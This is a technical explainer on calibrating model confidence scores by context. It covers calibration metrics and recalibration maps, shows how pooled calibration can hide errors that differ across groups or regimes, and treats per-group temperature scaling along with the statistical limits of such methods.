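# Context-dependent calibration: adjusting confidence scores by group, regime or input

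## Confidence, calibration and what an average can hide

A confidence score is the probability that a model assigns to its answer, or to an event such as rain tomorrow. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often its predictions come true, so about 70% of the predictions scored 0.7 should be correct. Many models are poorly calibrated, and the usual remedy is a recalibration map, a function that corrects the raw score after training. Most recalibration maps take the score as their only input. Context-dependent calibration adds a second input, such as the hospital a case came from, the topic of a question, or the case's distance from the training data, because the same score can be too high in one setting and too low in another.

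### Stated probability and observed frequency

The idea of calibration began in weather forecasting. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, quote the UK Met Office's explanation that an 80% chance of rain means rain should fall on about 80% of days with that forecast over a long run. One dry day does not make the forecast wrong, and nobody can check the calibration of a single forecast. The survey also reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% (53%), so the forecaster had slightly underestimated the chance of rain in that range.

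For a yes-or-no event $Y$ and a score $S$, calibration is the condition

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s)=s \quad\text{for every } s.$$

With more than two classes, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) takes the probability of the model's top answer as its confidence and lets $Y=1$ mean that the answer is correct. Calibrating this confidence is a weaker requirement than calibrating every class probability, as Silva Filho and colleagues stress, but it is the natural one when the decision is whether to trust the answer.

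A reliability diagram plots the condition. Sort the cases into bins by confidence, work out the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and plot accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, since accuracy falls short of the stated figure, and points above it mean underconfidence. (The survey by Wang (2023), *Calibration in Deep Learning*, has these two the wrong way round.)

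The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between points and diagonal, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ cases fall in bin $m$, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$. The same formula works for the probability of a single event, with the event's frequency in place of accuracy. Silva Filho and colleagues give a toy example of this kind, with 30 cases in five bins. The bins hold 11, 7, 3, 7 and 2 cases and have gaps of 0.08, 0.08, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.05, which gives an ECE of 0.187. Most of that comes from the fourth bin, where the average score was 0.77 but only two of the seven cases came true.

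ECE depends on how the scores are binned, and within a bin, scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ECE tends to understate the true error for this reason. ECE also doesn't measure whether the scores are useful. For example, if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day has an ECE of zero.

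### Scoring rules

Scoring rules avoid bins by giving every single prediction a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability $s$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 or 0:

$$(s-y)^2$$

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. (Brier's original version, which Silva Filho and colleagues use, sums over all classes, so its penalties are twice as large for a yes-or-no event.) Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same forecast receives a log loss of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not, and the penalty is infinite if an event given zero probability occurs. Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty only by stating the true probability.

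The average penalty is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss measures how far each score lies from the observed frequency among the cases that received it. Refinement loss is the penalty that would remain after replacing each score with that frequency, and it arises because cases with different outcomes share a score. The forecaster who always announces 30% has no calibration loss and as much refinement loss as a calibrated forecaster can have.

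### Why correct scores after training

Neural networks renewed interest in recalibration. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, against 4.85% for a much smaller network of an older design. Part of their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still lower the log loss by raising confidence. However, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), newer networks are often better calibrated from the start than the models that prompted much of this research. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that language models generally predict the next token with well-calibrated probabilities after pre-training, but that later training on instructions and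 human feedback significantly degrades this calibration.

A recalibration map needs data the model was not trained on. A large network is almost always right on its own training images, so a map fitted to them would leave the network's high confidence uncorrected. Practitioners therefore hold back some labelled data, the calibration set, and fit the map to the model's scores on it without changing the model. Calibration sets tend to be small, which limits how many parameters a map can have.

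### Four pooled maps

A pooled map is a single recalibration map fitted to all the calibration data, with the score as its only input. Four kinds are in common use.

Histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins, of equal width or with equal numbers of cases. The corrected score for a bin is the fraction of its calibration cases that came true. If the boundaries are chosen in advance, the method fits $M$ numbers. It can follow a curve of any shape, assuming only that the true frequency varies little within a bin. But all cases in a bin get the same corrected score, even if their raw scores differ, so ten bins allow at most ten different outputs.

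Isotonic regression derives its bins from the data, assuming that a higher raw score never means a lower true frequency. The algorithm sorts the calibration cases by score and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate exceeds the next one up, it merges the two and averages their outcomes, repeating this until the sequence never falls. Outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The result is the non-decreasing step function with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. Because the number of steps can grow with the data, the method can correct any monotonic distortion but is more prone to overfitting, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes. The end steps are often exactly 0 or 1, and users commonly clip them to keep the log loss finite.

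Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters, a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

$$q=\sigma(az+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The input $z$ is the model's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, and the fit minimises log loss. The curve is exactly right if the logits follow a normal distribution within each class, with the same spread in both. With logits as input, a slope below 1 pulls probabilities towards the centre, so overconfidence is easy to correct. Silva Filho and colleagues' finding that Platt scaling does little for an overconfident classifier applies when the input is the probability itself, because the S-shaped curve then pushes probabilities away from the centre.

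Temperature scaling keeps only the slope. It divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. In a two-class problem, $T=2$ turns 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.60 into 0.55. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling makes the strong assumption that dividing all the logits by the same number corrects all the miscalibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the log loss has a single best temperature as long as the calibration set contains at least one error. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fitted map pushes every confidence score to 1. They suggest ruling out temperatures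 below 1 as a safeguard. Splitting a calibration set into small groups makes this failure more likely.

Guo and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-100 classifier's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% with temperature scaling, 2.66% with histogram binning and 4.99% with isotonic regression. Matrix scaling, which applies a general linear transformation to the logits, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted to 5,000 images, it raised the ECE to 25.49%.

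The ranking of methods is less settled than those figures suggest. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of maps in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, ranking them by Brier score. Smooth maps beat binning methods. Binning often improved ECE while making the predictions worse overall, as one would expect if it merges cases that the raw score had kept apart. For yes-or-no problems, Platt scaling on logits was among the three best methods on average. On their largest collection of tabular problems, though, no map consistently beat leaving the scores unchanged. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reported a different ranking on a benchmark of customers leaving a telephone company. Isotonic regression did best on four of five models, and temperature scaling failed on scores concentrated in two clusters. The right shape for a map depends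 on the model and the data, so it is worth trying more than one.

### Two regimes behind one score

No choice of shape helps in the following case. A regime is a group of cases, or a period of time, in which the relation between score and outcome is roughly constant. Suppose a model works in two equally common regimes, A and B, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80.

| Regime | Share of cases | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
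|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| B | 50% | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Pooled | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Suppose the model gives a score of 0.80 to 1,000 cases from A and 1,000 from B, and gets 950 right in A and 650 in B. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the reliability diagram has a single point, exactly on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. Yet the score is 0.15 too low in A and 0.15 too high in B. If the model is allowed to act alone whenever its score is at least 0.75, it will act in all of B, where it is wrong 35% of the time. If the threshold is 0.90, all of A will go to human review, even though the model's accuracy there is 95%.

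A pooled map cannot correct this, because it receives the same input, 0.80, in both regimes and so must return the same output, $c$. The errors in the two regimes are $|0.95-c|$ and $|0.65-c|$. They add up to at least 0.30, so one of them is always at least 0.15. Setting $c$ to 0.65 removes the error in B but doubles the error in A. Given enough data, all four maps would return 0.80, and a larger calibration set would only make that estimate more precise.

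The scoring rules show what is at stake. For any output $c$ the expected Brier score is

$$0.16+(c-0.80)^2,$$

so 0.16 is the best that a pooled map can do. A conditional map, one that takes both the score and the regime as inputs, could return 0.95 in A and 0.65 in B, and its Brier score would be 0.1375. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of 0.15. Log loss would drop from 0.500 to 0.423. In the terms used earlier, the model has no calibration loss at all and the whole penalty is refinement loss. Berta and colleagues state the general rule: a function applied to the score alone can never reduce refinement loss, and it increases it if it merges scores that carried different information.

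The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues includes a small three-class data set with the same structure. Six cases share the scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Two of them have true class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the other four have 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The best correction based on the scores alone is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, which doesn't match the true probabilities of either group.

The argument depends on the regimes sharing a score. If the cases in A all scored 0.85 and those in B all scored 0.75, the score would identify the regime, and isotonic regression, Platt scaling or histogram binning with a boundary between the two scores could return 0.95 for A and 0.65 for B. Temperature scaling still could not, because A needs a higher score and B a lower one, and a single temperature moves both in the same direction. In real data the regimes' scores usually overlap partly, so a pooled map may recover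 part of the difference.

Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* that calibration within each group guarantees calibration overall. The converse is false, as the two regimes show, so calibration error needs to be measured within each group as well as across the pooled data.

### Kinds of dataset shift

The pooled figure of 0.80 also holds only while A and B stay equally common. More generally, Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test data all come from one distribution, and recalibration does not by itself make a model robust when that assumption fails, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* warns. Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the calibration data and that of the data met in use. Three kinds have names:

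- Covariate shift: the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not, as when a hospital starts admitting older patients.
- Label shift: the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before, as when an epidemic makes one disease more common.
- Concept shift: the relation between input and outcome changes, as when a new treatment lowers the death rate among patients with the same symptoms.

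## Defining and measuring calibration within a context

Adding a context variable $C$ to the definition of calibration makes it stricter. For a score $S$ and an outcome $Y$ of 1 or 0, ordinary calibration is the condition

$$E[Y\mid S]=S,$$

and calibration within a context is the condition

$$E[Y\mid S,C]=S.$$

The second condition compares scores with frequencies separately for every value of the context. The two-regime example, in which every score is 0.80, meets only the first condition. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes calibration as relative to an information level. Someone who knows only the score can treat 0.80 as the probability, but someone who also knows the regime should not.

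### From groups to single inputs

The second condition gets harder to meet as the context gets more detailed. From coarse to fine, the usual choices are:

- Groups: the scores must match the frequencies within each hospital, say, or each topic.
- A continuous variable: the scores must match the frequencies at every age. This implies calibration in every age band, since a band only averages over ages.
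- Neighbourhoods: the scores must match the frequencies among the inputs most similar to any given one.
- Single inputs: the score must be right for each input $X$ on its own.

This order is only rough, because calibration at every age does not imply calibration in every hospital, and a neighbourhood can contain anything from one input to the whole data set.

Calibration for single inputs amounts to knowing the true probabilities. The model computes $S$ from $X$, so anyone who knows $X$ also knows $S$, and $E[Y\mid S,X]$ is the same as $E[Y\mid X]$. The condition becomes

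$$S=P(Y=1\mid X).$$

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration* that a classifier can be calibrated and as accurate as possible while its scores are far from the true probabilities. For example, a classifier might give a score of 0.70 to two equally common kinds of patient, whose true probabilities of the event are 0.55 and 0.85. The score is calibrated because those probabilities average 0.70, and predicting the event is the best guess for both kinds, but the score is off by 0.15 for every patient.

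The true conditional probability also depends on which inputs the model receives. If the hospital is not among them, $P(Y=1\mid X)$ averages over hospitals and can be too high for one hospital and too low for another. A recalibration map may therefore benefit from a context variable that was not a model input.

### The most that context can gain

How much could a conditional map improve on a pooled one? With unlimited data, the best pooled map returns $E[Y\mid S]$, and its expected Brier score is the variance in the outcome that remains once the score is known, $E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S)]$. The best conditional map returns $E[Y\mid S,C]$, with an expected Brier score of $E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S,C)]$. The law of total variance connects the two:

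$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S)=E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S,C)\mid S\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid S,C]\mid S\bigr).$$

Averaging over the scores and subtracting gives the gain:

$$\text{gain}=E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid S,C]\mid S)\bigr].$$

Among cases that share a score, the frequency of the event may differ between contexts. The variance of these frequencies, averaged over all scores, is the most that the context can contribute.

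In the two-regime example, every case has the same score, but the frequency is 0.95 for half of the cases and 0.65 for the other half. The variance of the frequency is $0.15^2=0.0225$, which equals the drop in the Brier score found earlier, from 0.1600 to 0.1375.

For two regimes with shares $p$ and $1-p$, whose frequencies differ by $d$ at every score, the gain is $p(1-p)d^2$. If B made up only 10% of cases, the gain would drop to 0.0081, even though a pooled map would be just as inaccurate for the cases in B. If the regimes were equally common but only 3 percentage points apart, the gain would be about 0.0002, and errors in fitting a second map could easily outweigh it. A small gain in the average Brier score can therefore mean either that a serious error is confined to a small group or that a conditional map isn't worth fitting.

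Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive the same quantity as the "explained" part of the grouping loss, a term that *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) traces to Kull and Flach. The grouping loss is the gain from knowing the whole input instead of just $C$. With $Q=P(Y=1\mid X)$, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$E[(S-Y)^2]=E[(S-E[Y\mid S])^2]+E[(E[Y\mid S]-Q)^2]+E[Q(1-Q)].$$

The first part is calibration loss, the second is grouping loss, and the third would remain even with perfect knowledge of $Q$. The last two add up to the refinement loss, which no pooled map can reduce. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive the corresponding result for log loss, where the gain is the information the context provides about the outcome once the score is known. This gain is 0.077 in the two-regime example.

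Adjusting confidence by context does not always improve real models much. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They binned the images by confidence and used a decision tree to split each bin into regions where accuracy might differ, fitting the tree on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on the rest. They found little or no grouping loss on the ordinary ImageNet validation images. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. One network remained strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another even after isotonic regression had calibrated it overall. Similarly, a language model fine-tuned to recognise five topics had grouping loss on five unseen topics but showed no evidence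 of any on the familiar ones. These estimates are lower bounds, since a tree can miss differences within its regions.

### Errors by group and by variable

The simplest measure of calibration within known groups is each group's ECE. One can then average the results over the groups (over domains, if the groups are sources of data) or report the largest, the worst-group calibration error. The choice matters when groups differ in size. Suppose a hospital with 9,000 cases has an ECE of 0.02 and one with 1,000 cases has an ECE of 0.12. The average over hospitals is 0.07, the average over patients is 0.03, and the worst-group error is 0.12. Theoretical work often multiplies each group's error by its share of the population before taking the maximum, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) does. The large hospital then has the larger error, 0.018 against 0.012. A bound on this weighted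 maximum therefore does not guarantee the same bound on the unweighted one.

For a continuous variable such as age, Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compare accuracy with average confidence at each value $v$ of the variable $V$:

$$\mathrm{VCE}(v)=\bigl|P(\text{correct}\mid V=v)-E[S\mid V=v]\bigr|.$$

The VECE is the average of this variable-based calibration error over all cases. One estimates it like ECE, but bins cases by age instead of confidence. Kelly and Smyth also plot the model's actual and predicted error rates as smooth curves against the variable, with 95% confidence bands. The predicted error rate is one minus the model's confidence. The model is overconfident where its actual error rate is higher than its predicted one.

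VECE is a weaker check than the condition $E[Y\mid S,C]=S$, because it averages over the scores at each age. Suppose a model gives half of the 50-year-olds a score of 0.60 and is right for 80% of them, and gives the other half 0.90 and is right for 70%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the VCE at age 50 is zero although neither score matches the model's accuracy. Kelly and Smyth prove that ECE and VECE can disagree in either direction, so it makes sense to report both. With two classes, one can be zero while the other is arbitrarily close to 0.25, and with many classes the gap can approach 0.5. They agree when a model is overconfident at every score and every age, because each then equals average confidence minus accuracy.

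Kelly and Smyth's opening example is a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease and was tested on 15,000 patients. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 0.74% and its reliability diagram lay almost on the diagonal. But a plot against age showed that the network was underconfident for younger patients, sometimes by five percentage points or more, and clearly overconfident for older ones. Its VECE for age was 2.04%.

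Their largest discrepancy between ECE and VECE came from 1994 census data, where a network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before recalibration, the network was close to 100% confident at every age, and ECE and VECE were both 20.67%. Beta calibration, a relative of Platt scaling that takes probabilities as input, reduced the ECE to 1.65% but the VECE only to 9.59%. The corrected confidence still barely changed with age, while the error rate peaked at around 50, so the model was overconfident between 35 and 65 and underconfident outside that range, by up to 23 points.

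Kelly and Smyth used this data set and three others to compare the best pooled map with a conditional method that fits a separate map to each of a few ranges of the variable.

| Data and variable | ECE, pooled | VECE, pooled | ECE, conditional | VECE, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, age | 1.65% | 9.59% | 1.64% | 2.11% |
| Bank marketing, customer age | 2.38% | 2.83% | 2.10% | 0.52% |
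| Yelp reviews, length | 1.73% | 0.37% | 1.70% | 0.23% |
| Small images, human reaction time | 0.80% | 1.12% | 1.18% | 0.86% |

The conditional map always had a lower VECE than the pooled map, but the size of the benefit varied widely. For the Yelp reviews, the pooled map had already removed most of the calibration error by length. On the images, the conditional map raised the ECE, and the classifier's error rate rose from 2.8% without recalibration to 4.0%. The census model is an extreme case because its original confidence contained so little information about its errors. It shows that a low ECE can coexist with a large calibration error by age, but not that this is typical.

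### Errors in a neighbourhood

Often nobody knows in advance which variable matters. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, let similarity between inputs define the context. For a given input $x$, they take all the cases in the same confidence bin, give each a weight $k(x,x_i)$ that shrinks with its distance from $x$, and average the difference between score and outcome:

$$\mathrm{LCE}(x)=\left|\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,(s_i-y_i)}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}\right|.$$

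Here $s_i$ is the confidence in case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the prediction was correct. The bandwidth parameter controls how fast the weights shrink. If the bandwidth is very large, all the cases in a bin count equally, and the local calibration error is the bin's ordinary gap. If it is very small, each case is compared only with itself, and the largest local error approaches 1 because some confident prediction is always wrong. Useful values lie in between. Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to judge whether two images are alike, so Luo and colleagues measured the distance between features that another neural network had extracted from the images.

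In an ImageNet classifier, the confidence bin with the best overall calibration had a gap of 0.0061 but an average local error of 0.0411. Overconfident and underconfident regions had cancelled out in the overall gap. Some of the difference must be noise, because chance deviations also cancel in the overall gap but not in an average of absolute values. Without the absolute value, the local error defines a miscalibration field over the inputs, and its sign distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. Luo and colleagues also use the same weighted average for local recalibration.

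The local measure helps find poorly calibrated groups when group labels are missing. In four tasks involving faces, neighbourhood crime and reoffending, Luo and colleagues correlated several measures with the largest calibration gap in any confidence bin of any demographic or appearance group. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.80 for the largest local error but between −0.20 and 0.10 for ECE, so a low ECE was almost no guide to how well calibrated the worst group was. The local measure still depends on the features, because it averages over any two groups that the features do not separate.

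Smoothing can also replace the confidence bins. With bins, a tiny change in a score can push a case across a boundary and make the measured error jump. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023) instead estimate the outcome frequency at each score from a weighted average of the outcomes at nearby scores, then compute the calibration error of the resulting curve. This can be done within a group or for the whole data set. In *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), a smoothed reliability diagram mostly matched the binned one.

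### Noise in small groups

Cancellation within bins makes ECE too low, but in small samples there is also a bias in the other direction. Take a perfectly calibrated bin of $m$ cases, all with score $s$. Its accuracy will rarely be exactly $s$, and since ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, a chance excess and a chance shortfall both count as error. The average gap is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{m}}.$$

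Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance will create a gap between the scores in a bin and the observed accuracy. At a score of 0.80, the gap averages about 0.01 with 1,000 cases in the bin, 0.03 with 100 and 0.10 with 10. So if a group has only 100 cases, all scored near 0.80 and sorted into ten bins of 10, this model's expected calibration error (ECE) for the group will be about 0.10.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this with a million simulated samples of 200 cases each from a perfectly calibrated model. The usual 15 equal-width bins systematically produced large errors. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it penalises the models that users want to find. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the size of the bias can also differ between models, so comparing them does not necessarily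 cancel it out.

Some estimators measure calibration error better than ordinary ECE. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases, combined with either a formula that subtracts the estimated bias or a rule that uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin. In ten tests on image classifiers, the rule led to the same choice of recalibration method as a more elaborate estimate of the true error seven times, compared with three for ordinary ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a fitted recalibration map. To estimate the average absolute error, the map only needs to correctly identify whether each score is too high or too low.

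The gain formula has the same problem, since the observed frequencies in small groups differ by chance even when the true frequencies are equal. Two groups of 25 cases, both with a true accuracy of 0.80, will have an apparent gain of 0.0032 on average, as much as a real difference of 11 percentage points would produce. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract this bias too.

Taking the maximum over groups makes the problem worse, because it selects the group whose sample deviates most by chance. With 20 perfectly calibrated groups of 100 cases each, all scored 0.80, the largest gap will be about 0.09 on average, even with a single bin per group.

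*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that predicted which Californian households had a tablet computer, using a quarter of some 134,000 households. It measures calibration error without bins by sorting the cases by score, adding up the differences between outcome and score, and dividing the largest total over any stretch of scores by the number of cases. Isotonic regression reduced this error from 0.057 to 0.004 in the whole population, but the maximum over up to 1,000 subpopulations, some with as few as ten households, rose from 0.41 to 0.53. In the subpopulations that produced those two maxima, a perfectly calibrated model would have had average errors of 0.20 and 0.19 by chance. This comparison understates the role of chance, because the largest of 1,000 noisy figures is normally well above the average for any one of them.

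To correct for this, Guy and colleagues divide each subpopulation's error by the standard deviation it would have under perfect calibration, then rescale to the level of the whole population. On this measure the error fell from 0.057 to 0.017. They acknowledge that a small group with a large, real error gets little weight until the larger groups are well calibrated. A hospital that must protect a small group of patients should therefore examine that group separately.

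Resampling can indicate how far to trust a group's ECE. A bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the group's cases, with replacement, recomputes the ECE, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. A wide interval is a good reason for caution, but a narrow one that excludes zero does not prove miscalibration, because ECE is never negative and each new sample has the same upward bias. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a variant that redraws the scores and then generates new outcomes from an assumed calibration curve. If that curve is the diagonal, the results are the errors that a perfectly calibrated model would produce by chance, so they are the right baseline for the observed error.

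A permutation test checks whether context matters once the score is known. It shuffles the group labels among cases with similar scores, recomputes the worst-group error, and repeats. If few shuffles produce an error as large as the real one, the groups probably differ. Because the worst group is chosen again after each shuffle, the test accounts for the number of groups. If the two-regime example had only 20 cases per regime, with 19 correct in A and 13 in B, about 4% of shuffles would produce a difference at least that large, so the evidence would be suggestive but weak. With the original 1,000 cases per regime, practically none would. The test cannot detect an error that all groups share, so it supplements a measure of overall calibration.

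### Limits on guarantees for every input

More data reduce the noise in any fixed group, but this does not carry over to single inputs. The clearest result concerns prediction sets, which are sets or ranges of outcomes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 95%. Conformal prediction, a popular technique, guarantees this coverage on average over all cases if the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. In its simplest form, it measures the model's errors on held-out cases and makes the range wide enough to cover 95% of them. But Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that 95% coverage on average is compatible with 0% coverage for patients under 25.

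Earlier work that Barber and colleagues review proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage for every single input. If inputs vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee must return ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because the calibration data almost never contain another case with exactly the same input, and outcomes there could differ completely from those nearby. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the result in a form that also covers class labels, where every label, right or wrong, must belong to the set with at least the promised probability. With ten classes and 90% coverage, the average set would contain at least nine of them.

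The theorem is about sets, but the same obstacle applies to confidence scores. If each input occurs only once, its single outcome is not enough to tell a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Outcomes for other inputs can help only if we assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities, as measures based on neighbourhoods or smooth curves do.

Limiting a coverage guarantee to large groups does not help if it must hold for every possible large group. Suppose coverage must be 95% in any group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of cases, fell into one group of the minimum size, the miss rate there would be only 5%. The resulting ranges would be far too wide for most purposes, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

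Useful guarantees are possible if the groups are fixed in advance. If the groups do not overlap, one can run conformal prediction separately in each. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a range for every sufficiently large group that contains the case and use the widest. This works well if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data, for example all the balls in a space with few dimensions. If the collection can separate the cases in almost any way, the guarantee is again no better than the crude solution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) surveys other compromises, including approximate local coverage and methods that assume the data are a mixture of a certain form. Multicalibration is a similar compromise for probabilities, which must be approximately calibrated only within each group in a chosen collection.

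## A separate map for each known group

If every case comes with a group label, such as the hospital that treated the patient, the simplest conditional map is a set of ordinary recalibration maps, one for each group. Each map is fitted to its group's part of the calibration set and then applied to the scores of new cases from that group. The groups must not overlap, and the label must be available when the model makes its prediction. Cases can therefore be grouped by predicted class but not by true class, which is still unknown at that point.

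Any of the pooled maps can be fitted separately for each group. The choice of map matters more here than with a single map, because each group's parameters have to be fitted on that group's data alone. With ten groups, temperature scaling fits 10 parameters in total, Platt scaling fits 20, and histogram binning with ten bins per group fits 100.

### Two temperatures for two regimes

In the two-regime example, the model gives every answer a score of 0.80, but its accuracy is 0.95 in A and 0.65 in B. Binning would simply store those two accuracies. For temperature scaling, suppose there are two classes. The logit of a score $s$ is then $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and the temperature that turns $s$ into $q$ is

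$$T=\frac{\ln\frac{s}{1-s}}{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

The logit of 0.80 is 1.386, that of 0.95 is 2.944 and that of 0.65 is 0.619. So A needs a temperature of about 0.47, which raises confidence, and B needs one of about 2.24, which lowers it. If the model later gives other scores, the same temperatures apply to them too:

| Raw score | Corrected score in A | Corrected score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
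| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, because it cannot move a score across 0.5. (Platt scaling can, since it has an offset.) It also keeps the order of cases within each group, but using separate temperatures can reverse the order of cases from different groups. For example, a case in A with a raw score of 0.70 ends up at 0.86, above a case in B that drops from 0.90 to 0.73. In a two-class problem, a pooled temperature never reverses the order of cases.

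If the maps are right, the new order is better, and it makes thresholds easier to set. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, give the standard rule that if acting wrongly is $k$ times as bad as wrongly holding back, acting whenever the probability is at least $k/(k+1)$ minimises the expected loss. For $k=3$ the threshold is 0.75. Once the scores are calibrated within each group, this threshold is optimal in all of them. Getting the same decisions from the raw scores would require a threshold of 0.63 in A and 0.92 in B.

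The reversal also changes which cases a model should abstain on. Suppose a person has time to review only one of the two cases above. The raw scores would send the case from A to review and leave the model to answer the one from B, with a 27% chance of error. The corrected scores would send the case from B to review instead, which lowers the chance of error to 14%. More of the review work now comes from B, so users in B may wait longer for an answer. Anyone who chose a threshold on raw scores also has to choose a new one. And if a group's temperature is badly wrong, its cases will be ranked wrongly against those from other groups, even though the ranking within the group looks normal.

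### Sensitive groups and rare classes

Brahmbhatt and colleagues tested the two-group version, which they call dual temperature scaling, on seven data sets. It fits one temperature for each of two groups defined by sex, race or a similar attribute. ECE improved on all seven data sets, but only by 0.25% to 2.29% of its original value, so an ECE of 0.100 would have dropped to 0.098 at best. They suggest that some of the models were already well calibrated. They compared the method with uncorrected scores, not with a single shared temperature, so the results do not show whether the second temperature helped. The validation sets were also small, at an eighth of the data, which left about 56 people for fitting both temperatures in the smallest data set.

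The predicted class is a natural context variable when some classes are rare. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single temperature cannot correct both errors. Their tool estimates a model's accuracy on unlabelled images from its average confidence. It chooses a temperature for each predicted class so that average confidence equals accuracy among the validation cases with that prediction. This requirement is weaker than calibration at every score.

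On 197 altered or newly collected test sets, using a separate temperature for each class reduced the average error of the accuracy estimate only from 7.33 to 7.06 percentage points. The error fell more, from 4.45 to 2.93 points, for a variant that also learns a threshold for each class and counts the cases above it.

A class that the model rarely predicts may have too few validation cases to fit its own temperature. Li and colleagues therefore sort the classes by how often the model predicts them, group those with similar counts into sets, and fit one temperature per set. This is equivalent to the separate method when every set contains one class, and to the pooled method when a single set contains them all. Most of their results do not use this grouping, so they provide little evidence of how well it works.

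### The price in data

Separate maps remove the error that comes from treating different groups alike, but each map has fewer cases to learn from. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases, spread evenly over 10 groups and 10 bins. Each combination of group and bin is a cell with only 10 cases. If the true accuracy in a cell is 0.80, the standard error of its observed accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{10}}\approx 0.13.$$

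A pooled bin has 100 cases and a standard error of 0.04. About one cell in nine will contain no errors, and its map will return a probability of 1.

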